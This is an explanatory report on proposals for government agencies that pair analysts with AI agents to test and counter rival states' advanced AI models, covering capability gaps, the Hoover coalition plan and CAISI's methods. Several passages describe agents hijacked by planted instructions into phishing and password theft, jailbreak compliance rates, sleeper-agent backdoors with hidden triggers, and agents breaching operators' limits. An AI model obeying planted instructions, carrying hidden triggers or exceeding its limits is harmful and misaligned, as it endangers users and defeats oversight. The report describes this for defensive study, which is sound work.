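# Government agencies that pair human analysts with AI agents to track and counter adversaries' advanced AI models

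## What such an agency would do, and why it is proposed

Under several proposals published since 2024, human analysts and AI agents at an intelligence or security service would work together to counter rival states' advanced AI models. The service would obtain those models, work out what they can do, and limit the harm they could cause. The AI agents would do much of the work, directed by named people who would be accountable for the results. Most of the proposals are for a US service to counter Chinese models.

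No plan published so far appears to combine all three tasks with a working division of labour between people and AI agents, and with separation from the standing arrangements through which AI companies share information, test models or set common rules. Each existing case covers only part of this, so anyone who wants to judge the full agency has to piece it together from several cases.

### Models, weights and agents

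A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model at the frontier in January may be ordinary by autumn. An adversary model is a frontier or near-frontier model that a rival state or its companies built or control.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Whoever holds them can run the model on their own machines and alter it. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access through an interface they control, usually called an API. Others let anyone download them, which makes the model "open-weight". Most of China's leading companies do this with their best models, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The difference matters a lot for security because a company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, ban a customer or withdraw the model. An open release gives up those options permanently,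 and users can strip out the safeguards, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, without a person approving each step. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. US officials and companies accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale, though several leading Chinese labs deny it.

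### Acquiring, analysing, countering

Open-weight models are the easiest to acquire. When the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the centre sent no queries to Z.ai's service, and it reproduced some of the developer's published scores to check that its copy worked properly. It also warned that tests through Z.ai's service, which customers use, might give different results.

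Where the weights are private, the agency has to buy access like any other customer, which lets the seller see its questions. Not having the weights can also limit what the agency can test. Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was published between those dates and covered only a selective set of cyber evaluations because of how the model was hosted.

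An agency can learn about an unreleased model only through intelligence collection. In *After Mythos*, a policy memo on frontier AI and US national security, Rosen and Covino call for a dedicated capability to track rivals' computing infrastructure, research pipelines and movements of technical staff. They also observe that American frontier companies typically use their most advanced models internally before, or instead of, releasing them. If Chinese firms do the same, a team that studies only public releases will always be studying models that are behind those firms' best.

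Analysis starts with measuring what a model can do. Testers give it a fixed set of tasks and compare its results with those of models of known date and ability. This is how CAISI placed GLM-5.2 level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a model six months older. But benchmarks do not show who uses a model, which can matter as much as its ability. Remler (2026) argues in *Red Lines*, a study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that wide adoption of Chinese systems abroad creates dependencies and gives Chinese intelligence more points of access, even if nobody in Beijing takes any action. An analyst following that argument would track customers and installations as well as test scores.

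Countering an adversary's model means doing anything that reduces the threat it poses, and the mildest form is a public warning. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models by "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026). The strongest form is disruption, and Rosen and Covino propose an exchange among the major model and cloud providers to detect hostile cyber agents and break up their operations. Open weights limit all of these measures, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. A government can still repair the software that the model might attack, or go after a particular system that runs it.

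### Four degrees of pairing

How much of this work an AI agent may do alone is a separate choice. Suppose a new Chinese model appears on Hugging Face late on a Friday evening.

- The agent drafts. An analyst downloads and tests the model, an agent writes a first version of the assessment from the test logs, and the analyst corrects and signs it.
- The agent sorts and flags. Agents watch release sites and technical papers around the clock, notice the new model, and put it on a short list for the analyst on duty, who decides what to do.
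- The agent acts after approval. It prepares a step with outside effects, say an alert to electricity companies, and waits until a named officer agrees.
- The agent acts and reports afterwards. By Saturday morning it has tested the model and sent the alert, and the officer reads the log.

The arrangement affects whether people can catch an agent's errors in time. An analyst can see the errors in a draft the agent has written. Errors in a short list are harder to catch, since nobody looks at what the agent left off. Requiring an officer's approval protects against errors only as long as the officer has time to read the requests. People can find a wrong alert by checking a log, but by then the alert has already gone out and can't be recalled.

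An agency could give its AI agents different degrees of autonomy for different tasks. An agent that tests a downloaded model inside a sealed network and reports in the morning risks little beyond wasted computing time, but one acting with the same freedom on a server in another country could start a diplomatic incident.

### How far behind are the Chinese models?

The usual argument for such an agency begins with the gap between American and Chinese models, which UK AISI describes as preparation time. A freely downloadable model may be able to match today's best closed American model some months from now, without the same safeguards, and defenders have until then to prepare.

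Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single index of general capability, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. 80,000 Hours put the lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests in December 2026. In the spring, CAISI had estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave the highest recent figure in late November, suggesting that the gap could reach nine months because Washington had tightened the rules on renting advanced chips in Asian data centres and American labs had strengthened their defences against distillation.

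The distribution of computing power also favours a lasting American lead. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

Separate estimates for cyber ability have moved differently. UK AISI found in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models, both Chinese, trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. The low end of the four-to-seven-month range came from narrow technical tasks and the high end from simulated attacks on whole networks, which the institute considers weaker evidence because it ran fewer of them. Barry's November analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed the newer GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier had stood six to seven months earlier. The two results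 come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap shrank and then grew. UK AISI also cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results.

凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026) reports a much smaller figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, which put the gap between the top US and Chinese models at 3% in October, down from about 9% in May and 15% early in the year. The October figure compares DeepSeek's score of 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark with 83.4 for Anthropic's best model.

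This is less of a contradiction than it looks, because a percentage of a test score can't be converted into months. When most strong models do well on a test, the best one can't score much higher than the rest. In CAISI's own results, the gap between GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview depends heavily on the test. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 and Mythos Preview scored 92.9. ExploitBench is more relevant to an agency worried about attacks, because it measures how far a model can turn known browser flaws into working ones. On that test, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 and Mythos Preview scored 57.2.

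Observers also disagree about the trend. CAISI described a widening gap in its DeepSeek evaluation, while The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed to an independent index on which the gap had stayed roughly constant, and suggested that the centre might have a political agenda. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian questions the worry that China is catching up. Qian writes that evaluations over the past year have consistently put China behind, yet people in Washington keep describing it as catching up, and none of those Qian asked could say how large a lead would be enough.

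Most estimates that give the gap in months put Chinese models six to eight months behind American ones. That is decent support for an agency that prepares for abilities known to be coming, and weaker support for one built on the fear that China will suddenly pull ahead. However, every estimate is based on models that outsiders could test. Remler would give the gap less weight, because a Chinese system able to run a cyber campaign on its own threatens the United States whether or not an American system is better. On this view, the agency should measure what a model can do against fixed danger thresholds. That seems right for deciding when to act, but the gap still helps with planning because it shows roughly when to expect an ability in Chinese models.

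### The speed of the work

The second motive is how quickly and cheaply AI agents now work. A security fix is published some time before the repaired version reaches users, and it reveals where the flaw was. In a controlled test described in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026), GLM-5.3 used such fixes during that interval to build working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

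*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports an even cheaper case from Anthropic's tests of a smaller version of the model. Chaining two known flaws into an attack took eight hours of model work, 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40. At that rate, one person could keep about two dozen such jobs running at once. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in the result, but Epoch AI's Firefox test supports the same conclusion.

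Government has moved more slowly. In June 2026 leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models were only months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure the risk were delaying preparations. Remler counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems and wants a public risk assessment within 72 hours of each release. By June the Commerce Department had published three assessments, each weeks or months after the model's release.

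A small staff cannot meet a deadline like that by hand, which is a good reason to let agents run tests and sort the results. It is a much weaker reason to let them take countermeasures without supervision, because a mistake may do more harm than a delay.

### Who does this work now

Existing bodies already do parts of this job. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from an organisation that places technical experts in federal offices, describes the American bodies' roles as of June 2026. Under a presidential memorandum of that month, the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the US intelligence agencies through an office known as ODNI, leads the collection and analysis of intelligence about foreign AI. The NSA, which handles signals intelligence and the security of classified networks, has an AI Security Center whose duties include helping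 willing companies protect their models against distillation. The CIA uses AI in its own work and analyses technology trends, though Horizon describes its part only in general terms. CAISI tests models, and by May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased systems, under agreements with developers that also allow testing in classified settings. Its position has since weakened. In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, described a centre with a new name (CAISSI), no permanent head and $10 million a year. It had stopped publishing its research and, according to two former officials, had been asked to report informally to the White House. UK AISI has about eight times that budget and, according to the UK government, works directly with developers to find and fix weaknesses in leading systems before wide use.

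## The 2024 plan for a coalition defence against hostile AI

The Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University, published the broadest plan for such work in December 2024, before most of the present American arrangements existed. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) proposed that the United States and its closest allies jointly work out what hostile states could do with the most advanced AI and prepare defences. Philip Zelikow is a historian and former diplomat who has directed three national commissions. His co-authors were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much work for the US government. They showed drafts to officials in several governments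 and to leading AI companies.

### Threat assessment and product safety

In late 2024, government work on AI safety mostly meant checking commercial products. Testers asked what harm users could do with a model that a company wanted to sell, and weighed that harm against the model's usefulness. Zelikow and his co-authors also want governments to ask what the worst people in the world could do with the best models, including models that no company would build.

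A rival state might train a model for its own purposes on military, criminal or behavioural data. In an interview published by the Hoover Institution, Zelikow gave the example of satellite telemetry, the readings that satellites send back. Tests of a commercial chatbot would reveal little about such a model. If a commercial product is dangerous, the company can fix it, but a government cannot ask a rival to make its weapon safer.

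The two jobs still overlap. A commercial model that could help someone kill thousands of people is a security problem whoever made it, and the same testers and companies would often do both kinds of work. The paper leaves out a third subject, the use of AI in targeting and autonomous weapons, because many people already work on it.

The 2024 plan described Americans as complacent about their lead. It cited Hunyuan-Large, from the Chinese company Tencent, as possibly the best open-weight model of the day. That judgement has held up fairly well, since Chinese models also led the open-weight field in UK AISI's cyber comparison of July 2026.

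### The defensive missions

The first mission is to assess threats. Hostile governments or groups might misuse advanced models, or a highly capable model might escape its operators' control. The main worry in the plan is strategic surprise, in which a rival gains an ability that nobody foresaw in time to prepare for it.

Under the plan, governments would name one or more lead institutions for the most sensitive assessments. The British and American AI safety institutes, since renamed UK AISI and CAISI, could keep this role. A lead institution would work both inside and outside the companies, so it would see trade secrets and have to keep them from competitors. Its testers would try to get the best available models to do whatever an enemy might train them to do, a practice known as capability elicitation.

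Governments had neither the technical teams nor the computers for such a defence. The paper mentions secure computing facilities planned at two Energy Department laboratories, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Lawrence Livermore in California, but under its plan companies would supply most of the computing power, skilled staff and models. It gives no budget, headcount or amount of computing, so it is little help in estimating what the agency would cost.

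The second mission is to build countermeasures. Much of this would fall to the people who assess the threats, because they usually know best how to stop them. Under the plan, the defences themselves would probably rely on advanced AI. Government would contribute data that companies can't get, such as classified intelligence and police information, and specialists might use it to fine-tune a company's model, that is, to train it further. This is the least detailed part of the plan. It offers vaccines as an analogy but describes no countermeasure to any particular kind of AI attack.

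The paper adds two broader missions, general preparedness and coping with uncertainty. On preparedness, it warns that AI could make unskilled hackers more productive and that American defences against biological threats are poor. On uncertainty, it notes that even the builders of the first computers expected them to have few uses, and it therefore calls for governments to experiment with existing models now. It takes no position on when AI might match people at most mental tasks.

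### Three circles of countries

The reasons for making this an allied body are mostly practical. Chips, chipmaking tools, data centres and scientists are spread across several countries. The companies also depend on foreign researchers, and enough of them must believe the work makes many countries safer and does not serve only American interests.

The innermost circle would handle the dangerous work. It would begin with the United States and the United Kingdom, whose institutes were already testing models together, and then add other countries willing and able to contribute. Canada, Australia and New Zealand would not qualify automatically through their Five Eyes membership, because that alliance grew out of signals intelligence and members of the circle should be chosen for what the new work requires. The plan predicts hard negotiations. Between 1942 and 1963, Washington and its allies argued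 repeatedly over how widely to share nuclear secrets, and even the partnership with Britain broke down for a time.

There is a technical case for keeping this circle small. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on testing for dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that sharing methods for drawing *more* dangerous capabilities out of a model could be sensitive.

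A larger circle would consist of the countries that supply AI hardware, which outside China are mainly the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel. In one version of the idea, the leading AI producers would share the benefits of safe AI with other countries that accept safeguards in return. The authors think this is worth considering but don't commit to it. They would also welcome China into a suppliers' group if it set up its own safety institute, but they don't explain how China would fit into a group whose leverage comes partly from chips that Washington already restricts.

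The widest circle would share scientific knowledge. Its model is the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report's panel then included thirty countries, China among them. In the interview, Zelikow said the allies could discuss general AI safety with Beijing, but not the most dangerous capabilities or how to counter them.

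### What companies and governments would each do

Companies would do most of the technical work. The plan assumed that public institutions could not match their money, staff or know-how, and accepted that governments would depend on a handful of firms. Governments would keep the authoritative judgement about threats, the secret data, and control over the safety of the testing. They could use a company's own test results, but would need enough expertise to check them. Regulation would stay with each national government, separate from the coalition body, which would otherwise find it harder to win the companies' trust.

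The paper lists ten issues for the two sides to settle. Seven concern what the work would require: money, chips, building permits, electricity, visas for foreign staff, training data, and protection of data centres from attack. Another is safety standards, which could shield firms that followed them from some lawsuits. Another is what companies would owe in return. Governments might decide which customers the firms had to serve, and limit their expansion into neighbouring markets so that public support did not give them an unfair advantage.

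Zelikow and his co-authors find legal authority for the plan in the Defense Production Act, a US law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. They think the act would let the president compel firms to take part and claim chips, energy and software ahead of other buyers. But they would rather rely on a partnership in which companies that perform well also prosper.

### Building dangerous models in order to study them

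The plan's most contentious claim is that the allies would probably need models "specifically designed, trained, and tested for their capacity to do terrible harm". The plan gives two main reasons. Defenders may need such a model to develop countermeasures, much as scientists handle a virus to make a vaccine. By building one, intelligence services would also learn which signs to look for when a rival is doing the same.

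How persuasive this is depends on what "building" means. Testers can run a model as its developer released it, fine-tune it with established methods, or invent new ways to make it dangerous. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) compares the third to gain-of-function research in virology, in which scientists make a pathogen more harmful in order to study it. It says such work may need very high security and a demanding risk assessment.

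Defenders can learn a good deal from fine-tuning alone. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make them as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The fine-tuned versions still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. OpenAI kept the fine-tuned versions private, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). But the company was assessing its own product, and a test before release can't rule out gains from techniques discovered later.

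The case against building new dangers comes from biodefence, which is also the source of the vaccine analogy. In *Biological Threat Assessment* (2004), Tucker criticised American programmes that studied biological weapons by making or copying them. In one, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a Russian strain of anthrax to test whether the American vaccine worked against it. In another, a CIA contractor rebuilt and tested a Soviet-designed biological bomblet.

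Tucker thought that such projects assumed terrorists had skills they lacked and encouraged mirror-imaging, the assumption that an enemy will approach a problem as the analyst would. He also feared that insiders might steal the results, and that other countries might mistake the work for a weapons programme and start their own. The fear of insiders had some basis, since the anthrax in the letters that killed Americans in 2001 appears to have come from a US biodefence laboratory, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. *United States biodefense international law and the problem of intent* concludes that threat-assessment projects make biological attacks more likely because they weaken the norm against deliberately causing disease.

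Not all of this carries over to AI. Tucker thought terrorists lacked the necessary skill in biology, but Chinese developers plainly have the skill to build strong models. No treaty bans harmful models as the Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons, though Beijing would still struggle to tell a model built to test defences from one built for attack. Theft looks worse than in biology because a stolen model is a file that the thief can copy and run.

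Mirror-imaging is the most serious problem for the Hoover argument. If the greatest danger is a model that a rival trains on data Americans don't have, for purposes they haven't thought of, an American imitation may be a poor guide to it. The imitation could also be more dangerous than its makers intended. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that gain-of-function research on future AI might uncover capabilities far worse than researchers expected, and says such research is prudent only under strict safety procedures and oversight.

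The paper calls the work "fraught, humbling, and morally challenging", and says government should regulate it as it regulates research on extreme biological hazards. It also cites RAND researchers who think AI systems can't reach the strictest proposed level of security without substantial government help. These points partly answer the worries about theft and accidents. The paper doesn't address mirror-imaging or a rival's likely reaction, and it doesn't say who would approve a dangerous experiment. The lack of an approver matters because, as *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) points out, governments have yet to agree on how much risk from AI is acceptable, despite the need for democratic deliberation about it. Secrecy makes that deliberation harder.

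Tucker proposed instead that defences be tested against an engineered pathogen only if another country had already made it, and only with the president's authorisation. For everything else he preferred broad defences and a faster response to new threats. His testing rule would suit AI better than it suited biology, because anyone can download many of the leading Chinese models, whereas Moscow refused to share its anthrax strain. A government can fine-tune a rival's model inside a sealed facility and learn much of what it needs at modest risk. Inventing a new harmful model is much harder to justify without good intelligence that a rival is already building something similar.

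### AI agents in the plan

Zelikow and his co-authors wrote very little about AI agents. Their plan uses human evaluators, and they treat the shortage of evaluators as a matter of recruitment and immigration rules. They don't consider agents that could run tests, sort intelligence or draft warnings, and they don't describe hostile agents that could carry out a cyber campaign on their own.

The plan lists loss of control among the threats to assess. Zelikow said in the interview that his group didn't know whether people were right to fear agents that become "too autonomous", but he thought governments should find out.

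The paper also warned that evaluation could become dangerous, but it did not describe how a model under test might cause the harm itself. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* had already noted in 2023 that a badly run test of whether a model can spread could end with the model spreading. By October 2026 the US government had issued ten voluntary measures for cases in which agents take significant actions without instruction and breach their operators' limits, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) The measures include limiting each agent's network access to an approved list, testing the controls before using them, and restarting work only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. They are meant especially for organisations that train or test agents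 with reduced safeguards, which the coalition's threat assessors would often have to do.

### What governments had adopted by late 2026

The United States had by then taken up parts of the plan, mainly in cybersecurity. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order also called for a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute fixes, a kind of countermeasure the paper had left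 vague.

Washington did not adopt the paper's advice on open weights. Zelikow and his co-authors wanted a presumption against releasing any frontier model's weights before an independent evaluation. Their reasons included that an open release cannot be undone and that the Chinese military was already using Meta's Llama 3. The 2026 order keeps participation voluntary and says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or preclearance. Even a compulsory American rule would have had little effect on models that Chinese companies release from China.

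The civilian lead has weakened too. The 2024 plan accepted it partly because it might help hold a coalition together. Two years later, the Associated Press reported that the Commerce Department's centre, by then CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that the NSA was taking a key role in the voluntary testing programme. There is a reasonable case for this, since threat assessment needs the NSA's intelligence and secure facilities. However, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors.

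The United States and Britain have continued to cooperate at the technical level. Their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 is the sort of work the inner circle was meant to do. The executive order, however, mentions no allied government and describes the wider cyber effort as "America First".

The partnership with companies has produced some useful but modest results. One is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISSI to measure how much models might help someone make something harmful, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Tests of this kind examine existing models. No government appears to have said publicly whether it has built the purpose-made harmful models that, according to the paper, might be necessary.

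## A government team that tests foreign models

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 and R1 models in December 2024 and January 2025, its free chatbot quickly topped the app-store rankings and surprised Washington. In *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, Fist (2025) told a subcommittee of the House Science Committee that the government should have anticipated this, because DeepSeek had published its research and its reliance on American chips was publicly known. But officials had no analysis of their own, so they initially relied on the company's account of what its models could do.

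Fist was director of emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress, which researches innovation policy. He estimated that DeepSeek's best work was about eight months behind the American frontier. He worried that the government had so few people who could work this out quickly. He saw the same weakness in 2023, when Huawei surprised Washington with a phone that ran on an advanced Chinese-made chip.

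He asked for a dedicated team that could:

- predict what unreleased models will be able to do, from weights, research, code or indirect signs
- interpret the specifications, firmware and manufacturing disclosures of foreign chips
- combine information from the intelligence agencies and the leading American developers
- forecast the consequences for national security, particularly in cyber and biology
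- advise on policies that need deep technical knowledge, such as the chip limits in export controls.

The team would need people who had worked on the largest models. Many of them are in their twenties, and almost none work for the government, where the median scientist or engineer is over 45. Fist suggested housing the team at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, which has flexible hiring rules, fairly high pay and a good technical reputation. He conceded that national security isn't NIST's core mission, so the commerce secretary or the National Security Council would have to assign it the job.

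The Trump administration's AI Action Plan gave part of this work to CAISI, the testing centre inside NIST. CAISI says the plan directed it to publish evaluations of frontier Chinese models and to assess their adoption abroad, their security flaws and any foreign influence through them. These tasks do not include foreign chips or forecasts about unreleased models, the first two items on Fist's list.

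### How CAISI runs a test

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from Z.ai, shows the method in most detail. A badly configured copy would make the model look weaker than it is, so the testers set it up carefully. They ran a compressed version because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own customers. They also used Z.ai's recommended settings and, for mathematics, its own prompt. CAISI reported that the maths scores fell by 5–10% without that prompt.

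For comparison, the testers used American models through their developers' cloud services. In the capability tests, these models ran without the filters that companies normally place around them, because CAISI wanted to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The American models and GLM-5.2 all still had the refusals they had learned in training.

The tasks ranged from school mathematics to hacking. In ExploitBench, each model received a flawed version of the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixes the flaw. It had up to 300 messages to build the most powerful attack it could. The benchmark covers 41 such flaws and gives partial credit for each stage an attack reaches. In PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps unpublished, a model must rewrite a program in another programming language, and hidden tests check the result.

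These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Rewriting programs (unpublished test) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| CTF Archive Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad science problems | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
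| SMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 12 points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test, and by 19 points on PortBench. Each PortBench score had a margin of error of about four points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 19-point gap. The public test may overstate a model's ability if the model's training data included the problems.

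CAISI found a similar discrepancy when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro that spring. The model performed as well as American models about two months old on the tests DeepSeek chose, but CAISI found it comparable to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

Nobody outside CAISI can check its unpublished tests. It committed to its set of benchmarks before it saw DeepSeek's results, which partly answers the suspicion that it picks tests to make Chinese models look bad. The politics around the centre haven't eased that suspicion. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates", a broader claim than 19 benchmarks can support.

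### From scores to months

To turn such scores into a lag, CAISI borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. Model *i* has an ability θᵢ, task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model therefore has a 50% chance of solving any task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all its results, and reports the abilities on a scale where a model with 400 more points has ten times the odds of success.

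On this scale DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800 points and GPT-5.5 had 1,260. A 460-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14. If the DeepSeek model solves a task 50% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. If the DeepSeek model solves a harder task 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 60% of the time. The lag in months comes from checking when American models reached the DeepSeek model's level of ability.

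A model's overall score can hide how strong it is in one area. GLM-5.2 matched a six-month-old American model overall, but when CAISI estimated ability from the cyber results alone, it matched Opus 4.6, which was only four months old. UK AISI also found it level with Opus 4.6 on its own narrow hacking tasks. Because the two institutes used separate tests, their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

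Small differences between scores are less reliable. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench in its own assessment, but the British and American assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, first published six days later, lists GLM-5.2 at 24%. Kimi K3 scored 32%, so it leads GLM-5.2 on either figure, but a lead of two or three points might depend on which figure is used.

### What the attack tests add

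The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack on the network takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and GLM-5.2 step 11, while the best American models reached step 28.5, according to UK AISI and CAISI. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable American models finished it in six and seven.

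The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms did not count against the models. Kimi K3 succeeded in one in ten attempts, so it can sometimes take over a small, poorly defended network once someone has let it in. That may still be enough for an attacker, who can run the model again on the next target. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any program on the victim's machine, while the leading models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks.

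### Refusals and hijacking

CAISI also tests how easily people can misuse a model. In 2025 the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around refusals, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions that testers had planted for them to find. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

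GLM-5.2 did much better a year later. It refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak. CAISI also tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on it, and none succeeded. Against an automated system that generates new attacks, it held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones. But it never refused any of ten ExploitBench tasks, which required it to build working attacks but didn't sound malicious. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

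An agency concerned with hostile states shouldn't rely too heavily on refusal rates. Anyone who has the model's weights can remove the refusals, and CAISI treats its results as a lower limit on misuse because it tested only what prompts could achieve. The rates are a better indication of how easily an unskilled person could misuse the model than of what a foreign intelligence service could do with it.

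Some results depend on the language of the test. When CAISI (2025) questioned Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in Chinese, the answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in the test, compared with 7% in English. Testing only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

Much of this work is already automated. Software searches for new hijacking attacks and AI models grade many of the answers, while CAISI's staff choose the tests and publish the conclusions. This way of pairing people with AI is fairly safe, provided the models under test stay inside their simulated networks.

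It has also become somewhat faster. NIST (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, 31 days after the model came out. The first results for Kimi K3 took a week, though they covered only cyber capabilities. A developer can make the job easier by holding back a model's weights. Z.ai said in August that it would delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

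### What tests of open weights cannot show

Fist wanted the team to predict unreleased models, but testing helps with that only indirectly. If Chinese models have trailed American ones by about eight months for some time, an analyst can expect them to do in about eight months what American models do today. This method works only while the gap stays about the same, and it doesn't help analysts anticipate the private, purpose-built models that worried Zelikow and his co-authors.

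Hidden triggers are a harder problem because they could be present in a model that testers already have. Fist pointed to experiments in which Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a particular condition is met. The trigger might be a date, or a sign that the model is running inside an American organisation. A test that never produces the trigger will miss the backdoor, and Fist said there was no good way to detect one. The tests in CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment didn't look for backdoors. A good score on hijacking therefore shows that outsiders found it hard to take over the model, but doesn't show whether its maker built in a hidden trigger.

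Having the weights at least lets researchers examine a model's inner workings. Fist proposed a large programme on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its answers, and compared its ambition to that of the Human Genome Project. He argued that defence money could pay for it, since the armed forces need reliable models of their own and a better understanding of their adversaries' models. Until that research succeeds, it is safest to assume that testing can find faults in a model but can't rule them out.

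Testers also cannot learn from a model's weights who is using it. In September and October 2026 an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A laboratory test could have shown that the model was capable of helping, but establishing that someone had used it required an investigation of the break-ins. To learn whether a military is using a model, an agency likewise needs procurement records, intercepted communications or human sources.

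### The September advisory on distillation

Other kinds of evidence can add to test results, as in the distillation advisory that the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued in September 2026. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had sent millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024 and extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. They thought the Chinese government probably knew.

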